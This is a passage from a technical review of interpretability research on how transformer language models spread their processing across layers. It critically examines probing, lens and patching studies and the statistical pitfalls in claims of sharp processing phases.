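An average of this kind can hide a wide spread. Suppose all of the gain for task A comes at layer 6, while half of the gain for task B comes at layer 1 and half at layer 13. Their expected layers are 6 and 7, so A seems to come first, although the model resolves half of B's examples before any of A's. Neither task gains anything at layer 7. If B's dataset had more easy examples, so that three quarters of its gain came at layer 1, B's expected layer would be 4, and the order of the tasks would reverse without any change in the model.

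In BERT, the spread was wide for tasks that involve meaning. Probes for relations between words and for properties of participants, such as whether someone acted deliberately, improved gradually across nearly all layers. The probe for named entity types solved many examples at layer 1 and the rest at various layers above it.

Tenney and colleagues also calculated which layers a probe relied on when it could use all of them. For many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples from the early layers. The same task can therefore belong to the lower or the upper half of BERT, depending on whether one looks for the layer where most examples become solvable or the layers a probe relies on most.

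The same study reports that individual sentences can also depart from the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked", so a step that comes later in the average order had revised the result of an earlier one.

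Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. With it, they found regularities stronger than those they could attribute to depth. They don't deny that BERT's structure reflects linguistics, but they doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

### Where the accounts place their boundaries

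The same doubt applies to the newer accounts, which use many different measures:

| Account | Boundaries, in relative depth | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | After the first layers, about 50%, about 90% | Layer swaps, numbers of prediction and suppression neurons |
| Guess-then-refine (Gupta and colleagues) | About 50%, on tasks with a fixed set of answers | Ranks of the permitted answers, activation patching |
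| Two halves (Csordás and colleagues) | About 50% | Size and direction of each layer's contribution, skipped layers |
| Attend first (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | About 50% and 70% | Freezing or replacing the vectors of earlier tokens |
| Mix-Compress-Refine (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | 20% and 85% | Massive activations, vector lengths |
| Concept space (Wendler and colleagues) | 50% and 88% | Logit lens |
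| Concepts the model could put into words (Gurnee and colleagues) | 38% and 92% | Jacobian lens |
| Conceptualization, reasoning, textualization (Shao and colleagues) | 6% and 94%, in Llama 3 8B | Similarity between languages and between layers |
| Seeding, hoisting, convergence (Lombardo and colleagues) | 20% and 79% | Changes in the matrices of a tuned lens |

Five of the nine accounts have a boundary near the middle of the model, while in the other four the middle falls inside a single phase. The middle boundary is the best supported, because there is evidence for it from swapping layers, skipping them and patching activations, none of which relies on a lens. Most accounts also have a boundary between 79 and 94 percent of depth, or between layers 25 and 30 in a 32-layer model. The position of the first boundary varies most, from 6 to 38 percent.

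Relative depth may not be the right scale for comparing boundaries across models. Lombardo and colleagues found that in deeper models of the same family, most of the additional layers belong to the middle phase. In the OLMo 2 family, each extra layer lengthened the middle phase by 0.62 layers, the first by 0.26 and the last by 0.11. In Qwen2.5, it lengthened the middle phase by 0.89 layers and the first by 0.11, and the last did not grow. A last phase fixed at six layers would start at 79 percent of depth in a 28-layer model and at 91 percent in a 64-layer one. In BERT, by contrast, Tenney and colleagues found that tasks kept roughly the same relative position in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions.

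### Methods that find phases in any curve

Lombardo and colleagues derive their boundaries from a curve of similarity between neighbouring layers. For each layer, they took the directions that the tuned lens's correction matrix affects most and measured how well these lined up with the corresponding directions at the next layer. The similarity rises in the early layers, stays nearly level and then falls.

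To divide this curve into phases, they split it at the middle layer and drew a straight line between the two ends of each half. The layer where the curve is farthest from the line becomes the boundary. This always produces one boundary in each half, and so three phases, even if the curve has no bend sharper than any other. Take the smooth hump

$$s(x) = 1 - |2x-1|^3,$$

where $x$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. In the first half, the straight line is $2x$, and the hump is farthest above it where its slope is also 2:

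$$6(1-2x)^2 = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.21$$

By symmetry, the second boundary is at 0.79, so the method divides this hump into phases of 21, 58 and 21 percent. The eight real models averaged 20, 59 and 21 percent.

The researchers support the division by showing that smooth, single-humped curves fit their data well, explaining at least 90 percent of the variance for most models. But a good fit to a smooth hump is, if anything, evidence against sharp boundaries. The boundaries also hardly moved when the researchers varied the number of directions in the comparison, but the same would be true of a smooth hump. Before searching the curve for boundaries, they smoothed it with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was two layers. This spreads a sudden change over about eight layers, so a real step would have looked much like a slope.

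Some of their other measurements don't depend on this method. The vectors that layers add to the residual stream grow sharply in the last phase, up to tenfold, and the number of dimensions the stream effectively uses peaks near the first boundary. These changes give the phases some independent support, unlike the smoothly rising hit rate.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) sets the boundaries in advance. It calls the first quarter of the layers encoding, the middle half elaboration and the last quarter output preparation. Its evidence is the cosine similarity between each layer's vector and the next, averaged over the tokens of 150 short prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third.

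They report that the boundaries are consistent across three models, but this follows from using the same fractions of depth for each. As a control, they ran the prompts through untrained networks, where the similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer. This is good evidence that training causes the variation with depth, but not that there are boundaries at one quarter and three quarters, because a smooth curve would differ from the untrained one just as much. The caption of another figure in the paper mentions "mock data", which is a reason to treat all of the paper's numbers with caution.

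### Blocks in similarity matrices

Researchers also look for phases by comparing every layer with every other layer. If the resulting matrix contains square blocks of high similarity, each block might be a stage. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer $i$, one calculates the similarity between every pair of tokens and subtracts the averages to get a matrix $\tilde K_i$. One then compares these matrices between layers:

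$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_i \tilde K_j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_i^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_j^2)}}$$

The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens in the same way, apart from overall scale.

In the simplest version of CKA, the similarity between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, so the longest vectors affect the result most. Suppose that a text has 101 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first token's vector has length 1 in the early and late layers but 100 in the middle layers, while the other 100 vectors have length 1 and are the same in every layer. The CKA between any two middle layers is then 1, but between an early and a middle layer it is only about 0.10. The matrix of CKA values between layers therefore shows sharply bounded blocks, even though only one token's vector changes.

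The same first token can also hide a real change in the other tokens. If the representations of the ordinary tokens were completely rearranged between two middle layers but stayed orthogonal to the first token's, the CKA of those layers would still be at least 0.98. A CKA matrix can therefore show boundaries where the massive activations appear and disappear, regardless of how the model processes the rest of the text.

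Using only the last token of each text would avoid most of this problem, although a final full stop or line break can also have massive activations. A simple check is to leave out the longest vectors and see whether the blocks remain.

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found three blocks, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. They pooled all tokens from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, but their similarity measure lies between 0 and 1 however long the vectors are, so a single long vector can't dominate their matrix as it does in the example. It is less clear whether the blocks have sharp edges. According to the figure's caption, the similarity of neighbouring layers peaks at the boundaries, but it should dip there.

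Their data on GPT-2 are more informative. For each of its 12 layers, numbered from 0, they calculated the linear map that best turns the layer's input into its output, and measured how many dimensions this map effectively uses. The number fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose steadily to 756 at layer 11. This looks like one abrupt change a quarter of the way through the model, with no second boundary after it. A single dominant direction probably didn't cause the drop, because the map's strongest direction was about 11 times as strong as the average at layer 2 but only about 5 times as strong at layer 3.

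The table with these numbers also gives each layer a role, such as "Syntax Analysis" for layers 3 and 4. But Fu and colleagues took these roles from earlier work, including the study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues, and didn't test them in GPT-2. It is doubtful that the roles apply to GPT-2, because RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, showed no such compression when Fu and colleagues measured it.

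### Comparing steps with slopes

A fair test has to allow for both a sudden and a gradual change. One way is to fit a curve whose steepness can vary:

$$y_l = a + \frac{b}{1+e^{-(l-c)/w}}$$

Here $y_l$ is the measurement at layer $l$, $a$ is the starting level of the measurement, $b$ is the size of the change, $c$ is the layer at the centre of the change and $w$ is the width of the change. The change goes from 10 to 90 percent complete over about $4.4w$ layers. The change is a step if $w$ is close to zero and a slope if $w$ is several layers.

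Researchers could test a three-phase account by comparing a curve with three flat segments to a smooth hump with the same number of adjustable values. They would fit both curves on half of the texts and measure how well each predicts the other half. They would need to hold out whole texts, because neighbouring layers of the same text are so similar that either curve could predict a missing layer. They would also run the boundary detector on simulated smooth curves with realistic noise to see how often it reports boundaries that aren't there.

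The test has to use individual tokens or prompts, because averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose ten tokens each switch from 0 to 1, one at each layer from 11 to 20. Their average rises by 0.1 per layer, exactly as it would if every token rose gradually by 0.1 per layer over the same layers. In general, when each token switches abruptly, the average at a given layer is the share of tokens that have switched by then.

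The spread between tokens distinguishes sudden switches from gradual change. At layer 15, half of the tokens that switch suddenly are at 0 and half are at 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5. The tokens that change gradually are all at 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0. Studies that publish only averages omit the standard deviation, which could settle whether the change is sudden or gradual.

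Gradual changes can also produce a sharp curve when the measure is based on ranks or top tokens. If the score of "Paris" starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per layer while that of "the" stays at 1.05, "Paris" becomes the top token at layer 11, although its score rises no faster there than at other layers. A single token can also cause a sharp change in an average. If one of 100 token vectors grows from length 1 to length 1,000 while the others stay at 1, the average length jumps from 1 to about 11.

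### A layer where answers settle

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters of multiple-choice questions at every layer, then averaged the rank of the model's final choice over 100 questions per dataset. It calls the layer where this average improves most the "hard decision layer". Almost all of the change in the average happened at that layer, so the rank must change there for most of the questions.

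The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The last column shows what share of the climb to first place, starting from the rank just before that layer, happens at the layer itself.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Relative depth | Average rank just before | Average rank at the layer | Share of the climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 2.54 | 1.52 | 66% |
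| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 1.97 | 1.36 | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 2.42 | 1.01 | 99% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 2.45 | 1.73 | 50% |

Any curve that improves has a steepest point, so finding a layer where the chosen letter's rank improves fastest means little. The sharpness of the change in Qwen means more, because the letter goes from an almost random rank to first place at the same layer on nearly every question. In the other models, a third to a half of the improvement happens at later layers, either because the answers to some questions settle later or because the ranks improve in several steps.

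In each model, the boundary fell at nearly the same layer across four datasets. The main exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it moved from layer 18 to layer 23. Across models, the boundary ranged from 56 to 80 percent of depth, so a boundary can be sharp within a model even though its relative depth differs between models.

Qwen may choose an option earlier and convert it to a letter at layer 25. When the options in one dataset were labelled with Roman numerals instead, its accuracy was 57 percent at layer 25 and rose to 77 percent by the end. With letters, it was already 70 percent at layer 25 and ended at 72 percent. The questions were the same, so the labels affect how sudden the change looks.

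Patching could distinguish between these possibilities. One would ask the same question twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and copy the last position's vector from just before layer 25 in the first run into the second run. If the vector already contains the chosen option, the model should answer with the letter that option has in the second prompt.

The layer was also less distinct when the models wrote out solutions to maths problems. In Qwen, the top token still tended to settle around layer 25, but the other candidates followed no clear pattern. In ordinary text, determiners settle earlier than nouns according to the tuned lens, and tokens differ in how long they depend on attention. The layer is therefore likely to vary more between tokens in ordinary text than between answer letters.

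### One concept at several depths

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured at which layers a model separates texts that express a concept from texts that don't. The seven concepts included negation, sentiment, causation and credibility, each with 250 pairs of texts. If $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average vectors of the two groups at layer $l$, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are their covariance matrices, the separation is

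$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_A - \bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

The measure is the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, its main peak was at layer 13 for negation, layer 25 for causation and layer 45 for credibility. If these peaks mark where the model forms the concepts, it does not form them all in a single layer or narrow band of layers.

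Many concepts had more than one peak. Across 35 models, Henry counted an average of 2.20 zones per concept. A zone extends from the low point before a peak to the low point after it, so the zones always cover every layer, and a curve with one peak gives one zone spanning the whole model. The count also depends on how small a bump qualifies as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10 percent of the curve's maximum to 0.5 percent raised the number of zones for the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

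The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that concepts appear in a similar order in different models. The rank correlation between a model's order and the average order had a median of 0.47 and was positive in all 26 models. In the second version, from August, the median was 0.05, and only 17 of 29 models had a positive correlation. That version ranks each concept by the depth of its highest-scoring zone, and a zone's score depends partly on its width. Ranking by the tallest peak instead gives a median of 0.43. When a model handles a concept at several depths, the concept's place in the order depends on how one reduces those depths to a single number. The "expected layer" of a BERT task has the same weakness.

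Henry also withdrew the claim of an abrupt "phase transition" between a concept's early and late peaks, because the low points between peaks didn't reliably coincide with changes in the concept's direction. None of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed. A single language model wrote all the texts, so some of the peaks may reflect how that model expresses a concept.

### Stories of different length

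Task difficulty could also shift the schedule. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift, but their measure averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Curth and colleagues used short family stories that required combining between 2 and 10 relations and had a single-token answer. For example, a story might state that Anna has a son called Ben and Ben has a sister called Clara, and the model has to complete "Clara is Anna's".

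In every model tested, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. The exact layer varied between model families, and was earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen 2.5. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories.

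Part of that difference could come from the models' lower accuracy on long stories. If accuracy ends at 80 percent on short stories and 30 percent on long ones, the short-story curve will reach 20 percent earlier even if both curves rise over the same layers. Dividing each curve by its highest value would correct for this.

The researchers also changed one relation in a story and patched in vectors from the original version, usually for 30 stories of each length. In longer stories, information about the changed relation moved to other tokens at earlier layers. It also reached the last position at an earlier layer on average, but not in a second set of stories with more varied relations. Story length seems to affect when tokens exchange information, but the patching results don't support a simple rule that harder problems finish at later layers.

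Training can considerably change the depth at which information becomes readable. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. Training only a small correction to the attention weights (a method called LoRA) left family words readable at about the same depth as before. Training all the weights made them readable much earlier, especially in larger models, and answers now emerged later for longer stories than for shorter ones. These models also could no longer predict ordinary text.

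Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that LoRA training left the hard decision layer in place in seven of eight comparisons, and concluded that the layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture. But LoRA may change too little to move the layer, since models with the same architecture and number of layers followed a different schedule once all their weights could change.

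## Tests on tasks whose correct stages are known

Nobody knows which intermediate results a model needs to continue ordinary text, or in what order. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" by identifying the tower, recalling its city and then checking the grammar, or it might do all three at once. If a probe finds the city at layer 14, researchers have no correct order to compare this with, so the finding can fit any of the accounts. To get around this, some researchers train small models on artificial languages, for which they can calculate the best possible prediction and the steps that lead to it. Others state in advance how a model should divide a task, then swap activations between prompts to see whether it does.

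### A language with known steps

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an artificial language with three levels of rules. Each level has eight symbols, and each symbol can turn into 2 pairs or 16 triples of symbols at the next level. The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. A sentence starts as one symbol and has 8 to 27 tokens after three rounds of replacement. The model sees every token but the last, which it has to predict. It can't memorise the sentences, because a single one of the 1,872 possible tree shapes allows about $10^{16}$ of them.

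The best predictor for such a language is the inside–outside algorithm, as Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) showed for models that fill in masked tokens. It first works up the tree from the tokens, then back down. For a tree in which every symbol becomes a pair, and for the right-hand member $b$ of each pair, the two passes are

$$M(z) = \sum_{a,b} R(z\to ab)\,M(a)\,M(b), \qquad O(b) = \sum_{z,a} O(z)\,R(z\to ab)\,M(a)$$

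Here $R$ is the probability of a rule. $M(z)$ is the probability of the tokens below a node if its symbol is $z$, and $O(b)$ is the joint probability of all the other tokens and the symbol $b$ at that node.

In a small two-level language, a sentence is either X Y or Z W, with equal probability. X becomes "a b", Z becomes "b b", Y becomes "c d" and W becomes "c c". After "a b c", the last two tokens alone, "b c", leave "c" and "d" equally likely to come next. But "a b" can only come from X, so in the upward pass the algorithm sets $M(X)=1$ and $M(Z)=0$. The downward pass then gives $O(Y)=\tfrac12\cdot 1$ and $O(W)=\tfrac12\cdot 0$. The second pair must therefore come from Y, and the last token is "d".

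Parley's language is harder because the algorithm also has to work out where each group begins and ends. If "b c d" is a valid triple and "c d" is a valid pair, a sentence ending in "b c d" could end with either group. The algorithm therefore sums over every way of dividing the sentence.

### Which layers do which steps

Parley trained GPT-2-style models with 6 and 12 layers, then trained linear probes at every layer to read the hidden symbols and the missing last token. In both models, the most abstract hidden symbol became readable by the middle layer, while predictions of the last token kept improving through the second half. One would expect this order if the model goes up the tree and then down.

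The hidden symbols also became readable one after another during training. The table describes 27-token sentences, in which every group is a triple.

| Stage of learning | Training step examined | What the model uses | Newly readable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The two preceding tokens | None of those tested |
| 1b | 16,384 | The same, and that the last group is a triple | The one above tokens 22–24 |
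| 2 | 262,144 | Two levels of rules | The one above tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels | The one above tokens 1–9 |

Parley calculated the loss at which each stage should level off. In stage 1a, the model can't distinguish a real triple from a pair that happens to follow a suitable token, so the predicted loss is about 1.21 nats. Once it can, the predicted loss falls to 0.69. The training curve leveled off near the calculated values.

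The upward and downward passes develop together during training. At stage 1, only the first few layers do anything useful. In Parley's interpretation, the model at stage 2 goes up two levels and back down, and at stage 3 it adds a level to both passes.

A three-layer model trained on sentences that all had the same tree shape developed no separate downward half. The best prediction using one level of rules was readable after the first layer, using two levels after the second, and using all three after the last. On varied trees, three-layer models never reached the best possible loss, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for longer. So the same architecture can improve its prediction at every layer or build features first and predict later, and the data seem to influence which it does. But the models compared also differ in number of layers, so it would help to train a six-layer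 model on the fixed trees.

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer models to fill in a masked token in 16-token sentences with a fixed tree. Some models learned from data without the correlations that the upper levels of the tree produce. On the related task of identifying the symbol at the top of the tree, these models were exactly as accurate on data with all the correlations as the algorithm is when it wrongly assumes that the missing ones don't exist. Because the models match the algorithm's failures as well as its successes, this is good evidence that they compute nearly the same thing.

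But the usual version of the algorithm would need eight layers here, four up and four down, and these models had only four. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that a transformer can calculate the downward information while still going up, if its vectors have room for the extra intermediate results. So we can't work out which layer should do what just from knowing the best predictor.

### The same steps over more layers

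*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of artificial languages that share their upper rules but have different lower rules and tokens, much as translations share a meaning. With four levels of rules, the best predictor takes seven steps, three up and four down. The researchers worked out what each layer of an imaginary network would contain if it performed one step per layer, then used linear maps to predict these contents from each layer of a trained eight-layer transformer. The steps could be predicted from the transformer layers expected to hold them, and the errors followed much the same pattern as when the researchers predicted the imaginary network's contents from its own layers.

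The match isn't entirely independent of the data, because Doshi and colleagues chose the setting for their imaginary network that fitted best. In that setting, information fades by half at each step after the network uses it.

When they trained transformers with different numbers of layers, the same steps spread over the full depth of each model. The vectors for a sentence and its translation were always most similar around the middle. If seven steps spread evenly over 28 layers, each takes four layers, and the upward pass ends at layer 12 of 28 instead of layer 3 of 7, which is 43 percent of the depth in both cases. This supports stating boundaries in relative depth, at least for models that were trained on the same data and have more layers than they need. It also suggests that a boundary should look more gradual in a deeper model, as Lad and colleagues found with GPT-2 XL.

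However, not all transformers have a boundary at 43 percent. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes models that collect local patterns in early layers and combine them into a summary in later ones. The construction allows a shortcut in which a single last step replaces the whole downward pass. Doshi and colleagues found that their models took this shortcut when no sentence mixed the two languages, and similarity then peaked in the second-to-last layer. When each part of a sentence had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the other language and there was enough training data, the peak moved to the middle of the model. Changing the data can therefore move a boundary by almost half the model's depth without any change to the architecture.

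Not all computations spread out to fill the available layers. Parley's 12-layer model used only its first few layers while it relied on neighbouring tokens, and looped models can fit a whole sequence of attention stages into each loop. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase in Qwen2.5 didn't lengthen in deeper models.

Doshi and colleagues also derived a prediction about real language models. If early layers keep language-specific details for later use, then subtracting the part of each layer's vectors that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should leave mostly newly computed, more abstract content, and translations should look more alike. They did at most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. This is better evidence than a similarity curve that peaks in the middle, which many accounts would predict, but it is still only an observation of what the vectors contain.

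### Patching a request into another prompt

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a simpler division on existing models. They hold that when a prompt asks for something from a text, the middle layers at the last position process the request and the late layers fetch the answer. Suppose that one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. A second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. The researchers run the second prompt, but at one layer they replace the residual stream at the last position with the one from the first prompt. The account predicts three outcomes:

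| What the copied vector contains | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| Neither the request nor the answer yet | Bob |
| The request, but not the answer | Paris |
| The answer | Valencia |

"Paris" is the most informative outcome. The first prompt never mentions Paris and the second doesn't ask for a city, so to answer "Paris" the model has to apply the first prompt's request to the second prompt's story.

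In Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the new request about the old story as accurately as it normally answers questions. After layer 27, it mostly gave the first prompt's answer. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model does much of the work of interpreting the request at the positions of the question's words, and that attention then carries the result to the last position. The sudden change at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that one layer interprets the request.

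The researchers repeated the test on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using tasks that included questions about stories, translation, factual recall and code. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70 percent of the time. In 98 of these, the answer to the transplanted request got at least 70 percent of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The count of 98 uses the best layer for each combination, but picking the best of many layers is unlikely to produce such specific answers by chance.

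On questions about stories, the patch worked somewhere between 40 and 80 percent of depth in every model that could do the task. This range overlaps with the layers at about 50 to 70 percent of depth, where Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the current position still reads from earlier ones. The range also begins near the depth at which the set of possible answers becomes fixed in the multiple-choice patching test by Gupta and colleagues.

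The method also passed two checks. It worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector must represent what the question asks and not just its place in the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, the late attention heads behaved after the patch much as they did on an ordinary prompt combining the second story with the first question, though their direct effects on the output were about 11 percent weaker on average. This makes it less likely that the patch works through a route the model doesn't normally use.

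In large models, however, the patch failed on a task that only required finding an earlier string of letters and copying what came after it. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough heads to handle the request and the copying in overlapping layers, in which case no layer separates the two. In Llama 2 70B, the patch worked best at layers 39 to 43 of 80 on every task, however simple, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

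The components doing the fetching also varied between questions. On average, two questions shared only 18 percent of the parts of Pythia 2.8B that contributed most to the answer, compared with 83 percent when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same question. Some heads fetched the city only when it was Cusco, and others only when it was Valencia. The fetching stage is therefore a range of layers where one kind of work happens, rather than a fixed mechanism.

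More detailed claims about the request have held up less well. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models find a fact by its position among the statements in the prompt, for instance as the third of four statements about who eats what. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested a similar hypothesis by patching and found that it held perfectly only for some prompts, mainly those asking about the first or last items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) likewise found that in Qwen 2.5 7B, position identifies the middle items less reliably as the list grows. The two steps can therefore occur in the proposed order even if the model identifies the item differently from prompt to prompt.

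### Function, dependence and ordinary text

Request patching gives direct evidence that the late layers depend on the request, because the model's answer changes when those layers receive a different one. It is weaker evidence of what the layers do, because the copied vector includes the output of every earlier layer.

The test shows that the copied vector is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the layers before it are necessary. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity in models that combine ordinary attention with a variant that needs less compute. When the researchers transplanted the block of layers just before the one that reads the answer, the models followed the other prompt's request in at least 99 percent of cases. Removing the block reduced accuracy to 13 percent in Qwen3.5 0.8B and to zero in Granite 4.0 1B. The larger Qwen3.5 9B still answered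 every question correctly, so it must have another way to get the request to the later layers.

The grammar studies, by contrast, specify every intermediate result the best predictor needs, but Parley and Doshi and colleagues only read these results from the layers. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows that probes can read a result from a position where patching does not transfer it. In a model that infers a task from examples in its prompt, probes identified the task with 100 percent accuracy, yet patching the probed position never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. For some pairs of tasks, patching all the example answers together transferred the task in up to 96 percent of cases at layer 8, but almost never by layer 16.

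One could combine the two designs by patching hidden symbols in a model trained on an artificial language. In the tiny language above, replacing X with Z in the model's vectors should change the prediction after "a b c" from "d" to "c". In Parley's language, one could calculate the correct new probabilities for every such swap. If the second half of the model carries out the downward pass, swaps of the most abstract symbol should work in the middle layers and stop working at an earlier layer than swaps of symbols closer to the tokens.

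Even a successful test of this kind would cover only small models and a language without facts or word meanings. Parley's models also learned to predict only the last token of each sentence, whereas an ordinary language model predicts at every position. Results from small models don't always hold for large ones. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) found that three-layer transformers learn to combine two stated facts step by step. A large pretrained model given the same kind of problem, with irrelevant facts mixed in, guessed among the possible answers until it had brief extra training.

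Request patching avoids this problem because it uses large pretrained models, but its prompts are selected to have a clear request and a one-token answer that the model usually gets right. Much of ordinary text has no such request. For example, "She opened the door and" has many possible continuations and no single item to retrieve, so we can't use the test to determine whether the model divides its computation in the same way on such text.
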